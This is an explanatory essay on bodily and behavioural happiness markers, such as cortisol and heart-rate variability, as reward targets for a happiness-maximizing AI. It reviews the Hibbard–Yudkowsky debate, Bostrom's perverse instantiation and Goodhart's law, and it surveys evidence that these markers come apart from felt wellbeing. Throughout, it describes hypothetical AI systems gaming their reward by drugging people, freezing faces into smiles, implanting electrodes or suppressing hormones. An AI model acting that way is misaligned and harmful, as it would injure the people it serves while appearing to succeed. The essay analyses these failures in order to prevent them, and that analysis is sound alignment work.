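# Bodily and behavioral signs of happiness as targets for an AI that maximizes happiness

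## What a happiness optimizer would measure, and how a measure can fail

A happiness optimizer is an AI system whose goal or reward is to raise human happiness, as measured by some signal. The choice of signal matters because no instrument measures happiness directly. The system could ask people how they feel, or it could measure a marker, which is a bodily or behavioral sign of how someone feels. Markers include the stress hormone cortisol, heart-rate variability (how much the time between heartbeats varies), facial expression, tone of voice, the words a person writes and how they use their phone. These should all track experienced wellbeing, which is how good or bad a person's moments feel to them.

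Designs of this kind date from at least 2001, when Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed one as a safeguard. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would not hold, because rules are always ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Fairly simple machines would learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this learned recognition into far more capable machines as their reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. The capable machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and Hibbard allowed for adding measures such as health and wealth.

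Hibbard saw that a machine that maximized average happiness as a single number might earn reward by letting unhappy people die. He worried much less about whether machines could recognize happiness. In another statement of the idea, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, he wrote that it "should not be difficult" for simple machines to learn to read happiness from faces and voices. Small systems that use facial expression as their reward now exist.

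### The dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, objected on a mailing list in May 2003. His two counterexamples were an imaginary drug called "euphoride" and a vast number of microscopic mannequins with happy faces. Either would satisfy the reward, and the system would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to produce them. Hibbard (2003) reproduced the objection and answered it in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*.

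The euphoric drug and the mannequin raise different complaints. A person on a euphoric drug may feel good, at least for a while, so the marker and the feeling rise together. The complaint is that drugged pleasure is not what anyone meant by happiness. A mannequin feels nothing, so the marker is present without the feeling. Researchers can look for this second failure in experiments on people.

Hibbard answered that only a crude stimulus-response device would behave like this. An intelligent mind, he argued, builds a model of the world and uses it to predict long-term effects of its actions. Such a model would connect happiness with family life, shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, poor health and drug addiction. As an example, he wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moves him, but it never occurs to him to drug her or to replace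 her with a doll and a tape recording.

Hibbard's example supports his argument less than it seems to. He doesn't replace his wife's voice with a tape recording because he cares about her, and he listens to her voice only to find out how she is. A system whose reward is the sound itself has no such reason to avoid the recording. A better model of the world would let it predict what makes people happy, but also that a recording is an easier way to get the sound.

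The dispute resumed in June 2006, after Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter in which he asked whether a machine built on the 2001 article would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will also be able to build a system that recognizes human expressions more accurately than people do, and that tiny pictures will not fool it. In his public answer, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he argued that the scenario contradicts itself because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy to be too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

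In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) granted that the machine could tell a molecular smiley from a human smile, since any two images with different pixels are trivially distinguishable. The difficulty, he wrote, is which side of the line the odd case falls on. Suppose the training examples put three smiles on one side and dogs, cats and boats on the other. A huge number of rules fit those examples perfectly. Some of them count a molecular smiley as a smile and some do not, and the images alone don't determine which rule is right. The label depends on the labeller's purposes, and the examples contain little information about those purposes.

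Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story that, he admits in *Magical Categories*, may or may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. It correctly sorted all the photographs they had kept out of training, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers' tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and their photographs of empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to detect clouds. A larger network could have made the same mistake. In a message of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky adds that a weak system cannot produce molecular smileys, so nobody has occasion to label one "not a smile", and by the time the system can produce them, it is too late to correct it.

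Hibbard's best response came in his third message, on 15 June 2006. He argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with humans as it learns categories would come to classify things as they do. People agree about most classifications well enough to know what others mean, and hardly anyone thinks a molecular smiley is a human being. This seems a fair answer for miniature faces, but it depends partly on the signal of agreement, and Yudkowsky had already imagined tiny speakers producing such a signal by chirping "Yes! Good job!"

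Yudkowsky also argued that the machine could fail even if it learned exactly the concept of a smile that Hibbard had in mind. While weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once strong enough, it could wire human faces into a permanent smile. It would be correct to classify these as human smiles, though the people might be in agony. This argument, unlike the one about miniature faces, applies to bodily markers, because low cortisol in a living person is real however it was produced.

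Hibbard changed his view in stages. By 2004 he had proposed a two-layer design in which one process keeps relearning what human happiness looks like, with human agreement as its reward, and another learns how to act. In a message of 7 June 2006, he rejected hard-wired recognition outright but kept long-term human happiness as the basic reward. A week later he said that he would intervene if someone set out to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) conceded the main point, that his first proposal might lead AI systems to alter humans to express more happiness.

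Hibbard's repair had two parts. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) has the system compute value from its model of the world rather than from what its sensors receive. He gives the example of his own dogs, which he judges to be reasonably happy while they are out of sight in the kitchen, based on what he believes about them. His 2014 book, published thirteen years after he proposed reading happiness from bodies, stops using expressions as the measure of value. Instead, the system models each person as they are now and asks the modelled person to rate a possible future life between 0 and 1. The rater is the present person because the system could change the future one into someone who rates everything highly.

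The best-known version of the permanent smile comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He uses it to illustrate perverse instantiation, which means meeting a goal as stated but in a way that the people who set it would reject. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes his sequence of examples. Programmers tell an AI to make people smile, and it paralyzes their facial muscles into constant smiles. They add that it must not interfere directly with facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. They change the goal to "make us happy", and it puts electrodes into the brain's pleasure centers. The frozen smile is the same kind of failure as the mannequins, but the electrodes are more like the drug, since people might well feel wonderful.

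*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reports the view of Hibbard and others that a machine that reduced happiness to counting smileys would hardly deserve to be called intelligent. In the 2012 *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard argued more carefully that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn what humans value. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, agreed that such a machine could learn human values but denied that this ability would give it a motive to act on them. His reply seems right for any system whose reward is the marker itself. The marker is a weak measure of happiness whether or not anyone would build such a system with superhuman capabilities, and a wellness app with a badly chosen target has the same problem on a smaller scale.

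### Goodhart's law

The general principle, Goodhart's law, comes from economics. In 1975 Charles Goodhart remarked, in the context of monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", as *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later, more familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have distinguished four mechanisms behind the law. For bodily markers, the most important distinction is between using a noisy marker to choose among existing situations and intervening on the marker itself.

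The first case is choosing among existing options. Suppose a system compares 100 ways people already spend an evening and recommends the one whose followers have the best marker readings. The marker can be written as M = W + e, where W is experienced wellbeing and e is everything else that affects the reading. The evening with the highest M probably has a high W, but probably also an e that is high by chance. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) calculates that, in a simple model where r is the correlation between marker and wellbeing, a share r² of the apparent gain is real and the rest is noise.

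With a correlation of 0.5, a quarter of the gain in the marker reflects a real gain in wellbeing. If the readings follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 100 evenings will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the marker's average, and its expected wellbeing will be about 1.25 of wellbeing's own standard deviations above average. Searching 10,000 evenings raises those figures to roughly 3.9 and 1.9. People end up better off, though by less than the readings suggest, and a less noisy marker would narrow the gap.

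That reassurance depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same equation and finds only a very weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. But when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the correlation between the measure and the goal turns negative among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes this as a regime where further optimization lowers the goal. For example, the person who smiles most in a group of a few dozen is probably cheerful, but among many millions, the most unbroken smile may belong to a patient with tetanus, which can lock the facial muscles into a grin.

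When the system intervenes, it changes the marker instead of looking for people whose marker is already good. The diagram below shows why this can fail to change how a person feels. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

```
events, company,        experienced         marker
health, work     --->   wellbeing    --->   (smile, hormone, voice)


^


|
                                     drug, electrode, posing
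```

Someone who sees a smile can infer that the person probably feels good, as long as smiles mostly come from feeling. But setting the smile from outside doesn't change the feeling. In the notation of causal inference, where M is the marker and "do" means that someone has set it from outside, average wellbeing given that M is high exceeds the overall average, while average wellbeing given do(M is high) equals the overall average. This would be true even if M and wellbeing had been perfectly correlated beforehand. So making a marker more accurate helps a great deal with choosing, but it doesn't help when the marker is set from outside.

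A marker and a feeling can also occur together because a common cause produces both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from chatbots. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer, but a system that learns to reward length will get longer answers that are no better.

Other causal links are possible, and some would make the marker a better target. If smiling itself lifts mood, making people smile would do them some good. A drug that lowers a stress hormone might separately act on mood. An optimizer can also raise the marker indirectly by improving people's lives, which is what Hibbard had in mind. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes the danger as a system that works on the muscles or the neurochemicals and bypasses the parts of the world that usually make people happy. Which route is easier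 depends on the marker, and only experiments can establish which causal links exist.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows formally that a sufficiently capable AI maximizing a proxy reward will cause catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also shows that a crude proxy can still improve outcomes if the system's capabilities are limited enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a practical rule consistent with both results: a proxy needs to be validated under the selection and interventions it will guide, and some proxies will pass. A correlation between smiles and mood in people no one is trying to influence does not provide that validation.

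### Why read the body at all

Markers have some advantages over questionnaires. A person can tick "very happy" on a form out of politeness, but cannot so easily lower a hormone level to match. A wristband can take readings day and night without interrupting the wearer, whereas people tire of a questionnaire after a few answers. The more frequent readings are useful because a learning system benefits from frequent reward. Markers can also be measured in infants and in patients who cannot speak. But being hard to fake protects against a person who wants to deceive the instrument much more than against an optimizer that can change the person's medication, breathing or surroundings.

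Markers are also awkward to test. To show that a marker no longer tracks experienced wellbeing, researchers have to measure that wellbeing another way, which means using self-report. The best kind of self-report for this purpose is experience sampling, in which researchers ask people at random moments of the day how they feel right now. It relies little on memory and reaches people in their ordinary surroundings. Many experiments use only a mood questionnaire before and after treatment, which is weaker but still separate from the marker.

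Someone could argue that people should trust a good enough physiological index over a mood rating when the two conflict. People shade their answers to suit the listener, use the same scale differently, and sometimes misjudge their own state; a man may insist that he is calm while his hands shake. Thermometers are a precedent. People presumably first tested them against the feeling of hot and cold, but now believe the thermometer when it conflicts with that feeling.

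The comparison with thermometers is flawed because heat is not a feeling. People came to trust thermometers because their readings fitted with melting, boiling and the expansion of gases, which happen whether or not anyone feels warm. Experienced wellbeing is by definition how a moment feels to the person who has it, and researchers learned which hormone levels or facial movements go with feeling good largely by comparing them with what people reported. Researchers can reasonably use a marker to correct a single careless answer. But if the marker repeatedly conflicts with what most people say when they have no reason to lie, it is more likely that the marker has stopped working than that the people are wrong.

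Self-report is still an unsafe target. An optimizer rewarded for high mood ratings could coach people to give them, which is why Hibbard specified present-day people as the raters. Self-reports are a useful check mainly when nobody is optimizing for them.

When someone tries to change a marker, we need to know whether the marker changed, whether anyone measured feeling separately, and what happened to the feeling. Dissociation occurs when the marker changes but experienced wellbeing stays the same or moves in the opposite direction.

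| Feeling, after the marker moved | How to read the case |
|---|---|
| Improved | The intervention helped, by way of the marker or by another route |
| Stayed flat | Dissociation |
| Worsened | Dissociation, with harm |
| Went unmeasured | No evidence about feeling in either direction |

A study of twenty volunteers may show no change in mood only because it was too small to detect one, and an effect within the hour is weak evidence about mood over the following month. An improvement in mood doesn't prove that the marker caused it, since a drug may affect mood in a way that doesn't involve the marker.

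## Cortisol as a measure of stress

Cortisol is a hormone released into the blood by the adrenal glands, which sit on top of the kidneys. Stress raises it, so researchers widely use it to measure stress. A happiness optimizer built on cortisol would receive reward when people's levels fell. This would work only if people with lower cortisol felt better in ordinary life, or if lowering a person's cortisol made that person feel better.

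### How the body makes cortisol

Cortisol comes from a chain of organs called the HPA axis, after the hypothalamus, the pituitary gland and the adrenal glands. *Cortisol and Major Depressive Disorder* (Nandam, Brazel and colleagues, 2020) describes how stress triggers its release. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, secretes corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH). CRH makes the pituitary, just below, release a second hormone, ACTH, into the bloodstream. ACTH makes the outer layer of the adrenal glands produce and release cortisol, which acts on tissues throughout the body and helps meet the extra demand for energy.

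Cortisol also limits its own production. It binds to receptors in the hypothalamus, the pituitary and the hippocampus, and this reduces the output of CRH and ACTH.

```
hypothalamus --CRH--> pituitary --ACTH--> adrenal glands --> cortisol
     ^                    ^                                     |
     |                    |                                     |
     +--------------------+------- cortisol slows both ---------+
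```

The feedback makes cortisol harder to lower. If a drug blocks cortisol production in the adrenal glands, less cortisol reaches the brain and the pituitary. The pituitary then releases more ACTH, which stimulates the adrenal glands more strongly and can make up the shortfall.

Even without stress, cortisol usually rises in the half hour after waking and then declines until night. *Diurnal cortisol and mental well-being in middle and older age* (Stafford, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2017) reports that the saliva of two groups of older British people contained on average about 20 and 23 nanomoles of cortisol per litre in the early morning. A typical reading at nine or ten at night was about 2.4. A careless system could therefore cut its readings by almost nine tenths by moving the test from early morning to late evening. Researchers avoid this by recording the time of each sample and adjusting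 for it.

### What saliva and hair samples capture

A saliva sample reflects roughly the past hour. After a stressful event begins, cortisol peaks within 20 to 30 minutes and returns to its starting level within an hour, according to Andrews, D'Aguiar and Pruessner (2012), in *The Combined Dexamethasone/TSST Paradigm*. This makes saliva useful for studying a single event but a poor measure of someone's stress over a month. In one cohort that Stafford and colleagues used, men gave samples on two consecutive days. Only about 55% of the difference between a man's morning reading and the average carried over to the next day, compared with 35% for evening readings.

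Hair gives a much longer record. It grows about a centimetre a month and takes up cortisol as it grows, so the three centimetres nearest the scalp cover about three months. *Longitudinal associations between well‐being, hair cortisol, and self‐reported health* (Lawes and Eid, 2024) cites earlier work in which a month's hair cortisol correlated highly with the average of three saliva samples a day over the same month. Hair can't show which days were bad, and a reward that arrives every three months would be of little use to a system trying to learn from individual actions.

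### Cortisol and wellbeing in everyday life

Lawes and Eid directly compared hair cortisol with experienced wellbeing. Their 726 participants were working-age people in Germany who had registered as jobseekers because they expected to lose their jobs. Over a year, participants could send in up to five hair samples, one each quarter. On one day a month, a phone app asked them at six random times how far they agreed with the statement "In the moment I feel happy". They also answered questions about life satisfaction and eudaimonic wellbeing, which includes purpose, personal growth and good relationships.

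Lawes and Eid found a correlation of about 0.05 between cortisol and happiness, both when they compared different people and when they compared the same person at different times. Neither figure differed reliably from zero, and a link between low cortisol and happiness would have made them negative. Cortisol's correlation with life satisfaction was −0.03 between people, and they found no link in the full sample between cortisol and any aspect of eudaimonic wellbeing. The happiness ratings seem to have been informative, because they correlated at 0.57 with how people rated their health, though people who rate everything generously would account for part of that.

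Two smaller groups were exceptions. Among people who joined during the COVID-19 pandemic, those with higher cortisol were less satisfied with their lives (a correlation of −0.16). Among 224 people who stayed employed throughout, those with higher cortisol had less sense of purpose (−0.18). Both links are weak, and neither involves momentary happiness. The study also compared three months of cortisol with happiness on a few sampled days, which would have made any connection harder to detect.

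An optimizer would gain little happiness by selecting for low cortisol, even if the correlation were −0.019, the most favourable value in Lawes and Eid's 90% confidence interval for changes in the same person. In the earlier example of 100 evenings, choosing the one with the lowest cortisol would then raise happiness by about 0.05 standard deviations instead of 1.25.

Lawes and Eid also tested whether a rise in wellbeing led to lower cortisol over the following three months, and found no sign that it did. A system rewarded for lowering the cortisol in its users' hair might therefore make them happier and get no reward.

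Stafford and colleagues pooled four British cohorts, with morning cortisol measurements from 7,515 people aged 44 to 82. They compared cortisol with scores on a wellbeing questionnaire that most participants answered about seven years later. Morning cortisol, the rise after waking and the steepness of the daily decline had no reliable association with wellbeing. Higher evening cortisol went with slightly lower wellbeing, by about 0.06 standard deviations for each standard deviation of cortisol, but the 95% confidence interval included zero. The estimate shrank by a third after they adjusted for weight, smoking and social class. Correcting the unadjusted estimate for the unreliability of a single evening's sample raised it to 0.17, which is still small.

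Neither study rules out a short-term link. Lawes and Eid note that earlier studies of saliva generally found lower cortisol in people who reported more positive feelings. Researchers could best test whether cortisol follows feeling over minutes or hours by measuring both in the laboratory during an episode of stress.

### The Trier Social Stress Test

Psychologists often produce that stress with the Trier Social Stress Test. In the version Andrews and colleagues used, participants had ten minutes to prepare for a mock job interview and then five minutes to convince a panel of supposed behavioral experts that they were the best candidate. A camera recorded them, and they knew the panel would judge what they said and how they said it. They then had to do mental arithmetic in front of the same panel.

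In *Acute and delayed effects of THC on memories of stress* (2026), the test raised distress, heart rate and cortisol on average compared with a control task. But the people whose cortisol rises most may not be the ones who feel most stressed. *Acute psychosocial stress* (Campbell and Ehlert, 2012) reviewed 49 studies comparing bodily and emotional responses to the test. Only about a quarter found a significant correlation between the cortisol response and how stressed people felt.

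That figure counts significant results rather than measuring the size of the link, and a small study can easily miss a real link. Timing also makes the link look weaker than it is. People feel most stressed around the time of the speech, but their cortisol peaks later, so two measurements from the same minute may not match even if one response caused the other. Campbell and Ehlert list differences in method and differences between people among the possible reasons for the mismatch.

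An AI that relied on cortisol to measure stress could rate some people as coping better than others when they actually felt worse. In *The persistent effect of acute psychosocial stress on heart rate variability* (2019), the stress test raised cortisol significantly only in men, although women reported more negative mood. *The effects of psychosocial stress on dopaminergic function* (2019) compared 17 people who had experienced a lot of adversity with 17 who had experienced little. The high-adversity group felt more threatened by the test, but their blood pressure rose less and their cortisol probably did too (p = 0.06).

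### Lowering cortisol with dexamethasone

A weak correlation doesn't prove that lowering cortisol would be useless, since other influences on mood could hide a real effect. Drugs that lower cortisol provide better evidence. Dexamethasone is a synthetic steroid that acts on the same receptors as cortisol. The pituitary responds as it would to high cortisol and stops releasing ACTH, so the adrenal glands stop making cortisol. In *The Very Low-Dose Dexamethasone Suppression Test in the General Population*, even a very low dose cut average cortisol from 15.6 to 7 nanomoles per litre in 1,822 people.

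Andrews and colleagues randomly assigned 30 healthy young men to take either 2 mg of dexamethasone or a placebo at bedtime, then put them through the Trier test the next morning. Every 10 to 15 minutes, the men gave a saliva sample and rated how stressed they felt on a ten-point scale.

In the dexamethasone group, cortisol stayed at or below the lowest level the laboratory could detect, and the test did not raise it. Yet these men's stress ratings still rose as they waited for the interview and went through it, as they did in the placebo group. If anything, the men on the drug felt worse. The difference in how the two groups' ratings changed over time was significant before a standard statistical correction (p = 0.025) but not after it (p = 0.077). The paper's abstract describes stress as higher on dexamethasone, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. Heart rate differed much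 more clearly. It was about ten beats a minute higher on the drug before, during and after the test.

Cortisol fell about as far as it could, but felt stress did not improve. With 15 men in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Andrews and colleagues calculated that their study had only a 29% chance of detecting a small effect on saliva enzymes or blood pressure, and its chance of detecting a small effect on felt stress was probably similar. But the men on the drug tended to report more stress, so there is no hint of a benefit that a larger trial might confirm.

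The experiment is less conclusive about how cortisol affects feelings. Andrews and colleagues say that dexamethasone replaces cortisol in most of the body but doesn't enter the brain at this dose. So the men had too much steroid in their bodies and too little in their brains. An optimizer that tracked cortisol would record the low cortisol as an excellent result and detect neither problem.

Andrews and colleagues had expected people to feel more stress on the drug, because they thought a cortisol response helps people cope. They suggest that felt stress follows heart activity more closely than cortisol, since people can notice a pounding heart but have no known way to sense a change in cortisol. Some other experiments support the idea that cortisol is protective. Volunteers who swallowed cortisol before a stressful task reported less negative feeling than those who took a placebo, whereas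 an AI that minimized cortisol to make people feel better would be relying on the opposite effect.

A later experiment included women. In *Systematic manipulations of the biological stress systems*, a double-blind study, Ali, Nitschke and colleagues (2020) gave people either a drug to suppress the HPA axis or a placebo before a stressor. The drug did not significantly worsen men's mood, but it worsened women's mood in response to the stress, so lowering the marker harmed the women. In an earlier study, *Suppressing the endocrine and autonomic stress systems*, Ali, Nitschke and colleagues (2017) suppressed both the HPA axis and the body's other main stress system, and this also left felt stress intact.

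### Metyrapone and the ADD trial

Laboratory stress lasts for minutes and the volunteers are healthy, so lower cortisol might still help people who have been depressed for months, especially since some of them have too much of it. Metyrapone allows a more direct test than dexamethasone because it stops the adrenal glands from making cortisol without imitating the hormone.

The largest trial of this idea is the ADD study, described in full in *Randomised controlled trial of Antiglucocorticoid augmentation (metyrapone) of antiDepressants in Depression* (Ferrier, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). It recruited 165 UK National Health Service patients whose depression had failed to respond to at least two antidepressants. For three weeks, they took either 500 mg of metyrapone or a placebo twice a day, on top of their usual medication. Two weeks after the last dose, raters who did not know which treatment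 each patient had received scored the patients' depression from 0 to 60.

The metyrapone group scored 0.51 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.48 points lower to 2.46 points higher. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely. Patients' own ratings of their depression and their health slightly favoured the drug, but those differences could also be due to chance. On metyrapone, 58 of 83 patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 45 of 82 on placebo, although Ferrier and colleagues had reported that such events were equally common in both groups. The drug caused none of the serious events.

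It isn't clear that cortisol fell in this trial, at least for long, so the trial may not be another case where cortisol fell and mood did not improve. *The Role of Inflammatory Proteins in Anti-Glucocorticoid Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (Strawbridge, Jamieson and colleagues, 2021) reports that saliva cortisol was no lower in the metyrapone group at the main assessment. Patients had been off the drug for two weeks by then, so cortisol could have fallen temporarily during treatment. ACTH was markedly higher at the end of the three weeks of treatment, and Strawbridge and colleagues think the pituitary may have compensated for the drug and kept cortisol up. Among the patients whose blood samples they analysed, 23 of the 63 on metyrapone also didn't take it as instructed.

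So the ADD trial is better evidence about how hard it is to keep cortisol down than about the effects of doing so. Strawbridge and colleagues also found that trying to lower cortisol may do harm. Patients who took metyrapone had more interleukin-6, a protein involved in inflammation, and larger increases were associated with worse depression. Cortisol normally restrains inflammation, so a drug that interferes with cortisol could also affect mood through inflammation. The evidence for this effect fell just short of statistical significance when the analysis included patients who hadn't taken the drug properly.

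Some earlier trials of metyrapone were more encouraging. Ferrier and colleagues cite a positive study in patients who were more acutely unwell, and a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, which suggested that drugs of this type might help. Strawbridge and colleagues point out that small or unblinded studies tend to exaggerate benefits. They also note that the ADD patients did not have raised cortisol at the start, so the drug may have had nothing to correct. Both explanations seem plausible, and a trial limited to patients with high cortisol would help distinguish between them.

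Even if the earlier results are right, they give little support for using cortisol as a target. Nandam and colleagues accept that metyrapone improved mood in some trials, but conclude that the benefit did not appear to depend on cortisol levels. A system rewarded for lower cortisol could not have told from the readings which patients the drug was helping.

### When treatment raises cortisol

Mifepristone blocks one of the main receptors through which cortisol acts. It also blocks the receptors that restrain the HPA axis, so the body makes more cortisol. A blood test then shows high cortisol even though the hormone is having less effect than usual, so the result can't be interpreted the same way as one taken before treatment. Doctors hoped the drug would help people with depression and psychotic symptoms such as delusions. It has shown some benefit for the psychotic symptoms but not for the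 depression, and Nandam and colleagues count three failed phase 3 trials, the large trials that normally come before approval.

Single doses of several common antidepressants, including citalopram and fluoxetine, raised cortisol in healthy volunteers. An AI that judged treatments by their immediate effect on cortisol would reject these drugs after the first dose. It might instead choose mirtazapine, an antidepressant that lowers cortisol after a single dose.

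Longer treatment often brings cortisol back towards normal, but the change does not track recovery. Nandam and colleagues describe a comparison of amitriptyline and paroxetine in 94 depressed patients. The two drugs worked about equally well, yet cortisol fell only in the patients who got better on amitriptyline. In another study, 12 patients recovered on mirtazapine. Their cortisol was lower for five weeks, then rose above its starting level, and by the end it could not be used to distinguish them from patients who had not recovered.

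### Too little cortisol and too much

In Addison's disease, damaged adrenal glands produce too little cortisol. People with the disease are typically exhausted and lose weight, and they may become depressed or irritable. Without replacement hormones, it can kill them. An AI that simply minimized cortisol would push people toward this outcome, though no one who set a cortisol target would want it.

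Low or unresponsive cortisol also appears in people with psychological problems. Some studies have found lower cortisol in people with post-traumatic stress disorder, though the results are mixed. Nandam and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which depressed patients tended to have a flat cortisol response to stress, with a smaller rise and a slower recovery. They also describe a study of adolescents who had lived through stressful events. Those with recurrent depression had a persistently raised cortisol response to a stressful task, while those in their first episode had an unusually small one. Judged by cortisol alone, one depressed group would have seemed highly stressed and the other calm.

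High cortisol doesn't always mean distress, either. Hard exercise raises it, and so can exciting events such as a parachute jump, which many people pay to do. *Cell-free DNA release under psychosocial and physical stress conditions* (2018) found that physical and social stress both made people tense, but only social stress made them more anxious. Lawes and Eid suggest that the cortisol system responds particularly to unfamiliar challenges, lack of control and the risk of being judged by others. An AI could therefore lower its users' cortisol by steering them away from sport, new jobs and first dates, which would leave many of them worse off.

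The best evidence for cortisol as a target comes from Cushing's syndrome, in which the body is exposed to too much cortisol for months or years, often because of a tumour in the pituitary or an adrenal gland. Depression, irritability and poor sleep are common. When surgery or medication lowers cortisol, mood often improves, although this can take a long time and some patients never fully recover. Treatment also changes weight, strength and appearance, and being cured of a serious illness is itself a reason to feel better. But steroid medicines can disturb mood too, so the excess hormone probably causes at least part of the problem. Severe depression fits this pattern to some extent. Nandam and colleagues find that a raised cortisol response to stress is associated with severe and acute forms of depression but not with mild or atypical ones.

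Addison's and Cushing's suggest that wellbeing suffers when cortisol is either very low or very high. An engineer could therefore reward the system for keeping cortisol within a healthy range and a normal daily rhythm. This would remove the incentive to suppress the hormone and could help detect a disease that needs treatment. But most people are already within that range, and differences within it don't seem to matter much. Stafford and colleagues looked in their four cohorts for a curved relationship, with people in the middle feeling better than those at either end, and found none.

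## Heart-rate variability as a measure of calm

Heart-rate variability (HRV), the variation in the time between heartbeats, tends to be higher when people are relaxed and lower when they are under strain. Many fitness trackers already convert it into a daily score and base advice on it. A happiness optimizer built on HRV would receive reward when people's readings rose.

### How breathing changes the heartbeat

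HRV comes largely from the vagus nerve, which runs from the brainstem to the heart, lungs and gut. Its signals slow the heart. *Breathwork for Chronic Stress and Mental Health* (Siebieszuk, Płoński and Baranowski, 2025) explains that these signals weaken when a person breathes in, so the heart speeds up, and return when the person breathes out, so it slows again. The vagus is the main nerve of the parasympathetic nervous system, which dominates during rest and digestion. The sympathetic nervous system prepares the body for effort or danger and speeds the heart.

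Researchers treat high heart-rate variability (HRV) as a sign of calm because a relaxed person usually has more vagal activity, which makes their heart slow more with each breath out. But HRV also depends on how fast the person is breathing. Healthy adults at rest take 9 to 20 breaths a minute, and HRV is highest at about six.

That peak comes from the baroreflex, which keeps blood pressure steady. When pressure rises, the baroreflex slows the heart, but the pressure takes a few seconds to respond. Because of this delay, heart rate and blood pressure tend to rise and fall about once every ten seconds. Breathing at the same rate reinforces this rhythm, so heart rate swings more widely whether or not the person feels any calmer.

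### How researchers calculate HRV

The most common measure of heart-rate variability in wearables research is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. To calculate it, researchers take the change from each interval between heartbeats to the next, square the changes, average the squares and take the square root. For intervals of 800, 850, 790 and 860 milliseconds (ms), the changes are 50, −60 and 70 ms, and the RMSSD is about 61 ms.

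```
changes:       +50      -60      +70
squares:     2,500    3,600    4,900
average:     11,000 / 3 = 3,667
square root: about 61 ms
```

RMSSD is calculated from the differences between successive heartbeat intervals, so it responds mainly to fast changes. Intervals of 800, 820, 840 and 860 ms span 60 ms, but their RMSSD is only 20 ms because each step is 20 ms. This matters during slow breathing, when each rise and fall in heart rate takes more beats. If heartbeats come about 0.85 seconds apart, a swing of a given size produces less than half as much RMSSD at six breaths a minute as at fifteen. Slow breathing usually raises RMSSD anyway because it makes the swing larger, but Siebieszuk and colleagues warn that RMSSD may not capture the change reliably.

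Researchers also divide HRV by the speed of the rhythm. High-frequency HRV covers rhythms that repeat 9 to 24 times a minute, which includes most normal breathing. Low-frequency HRV covers slower rhythms, down to about 2.4 a minute. Slowing from 12 breaths a minute to six therefore moves the breathing rhythm from the high-frequency band to the low-frequency one.

Some studies divide low-frequency HRV by high-frequency HRV and treat a high ratio as a sign of stress. Slow breathing can make this ratio badly misleading. *Singing at 0.1 Hz as a Resonance Frequency Intervention* (Tanzmeister, Rominger and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment whose group averages imply that five minutes of slow breathing raised the ratio from about 1 to about 10. If one AI system treated a rise in low-frequency HRV as a sign of calm and another treated a rise in the ratio as a sign of stress, they could reach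 opposite conclusions about the same person breathing slowly.

Very high readings can also come from illness. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting properly, and the intervals between heartbeats vary almost at random. This can push RMSSD far above a healthy person's level. Software can screen out many irregular beats, but an AI that looked for the highest RMSSD among millions of users might mistake people with heart disease for the calmest people.

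### Whether people with higher HRV feel better

Researchers disagree about how closely HRV tracks wellbeing. Yoo, Nashiro and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal neuroimaging data from a 5-week heart rate variability biofeedback*, call it one of the most consistent correlates of emotional wellbeing and stress. Wilkie, Fisher and Kemp (2022), in *The Complex Construct of Wellbeing and the Role of Vagal Function*, note that several large studies have found no direct association with wellbeing. They suggest that the vagus nerve may improve wellbeing in the longer run by supporting health and social connection, even if HRV is not a measure of wellbeing itself.

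In one of those large studies, published in 2017, Sloan and colleagues recorded the heartbeats of nearly 1,000 middle-aged and older Americans for 11 minutes each. People with higher HRV reported less negative emotion, but did not report more positive emotion or score higher on a range of wellbeing measures.

In *Resting vagally‐mediated heart rate variability in the laboratory*, Bylsma, DeMarree and colleagues (2024) recorded the resting HRV of 303 adults and then sent them six short surveys a day for a week. HRV's correlation with positive feeling was between 0.05 and 0.07, depending on how they measured HRV, and with negative feeling it was between −0.06 and −0.09. None of these correlations differed reliably from zero.

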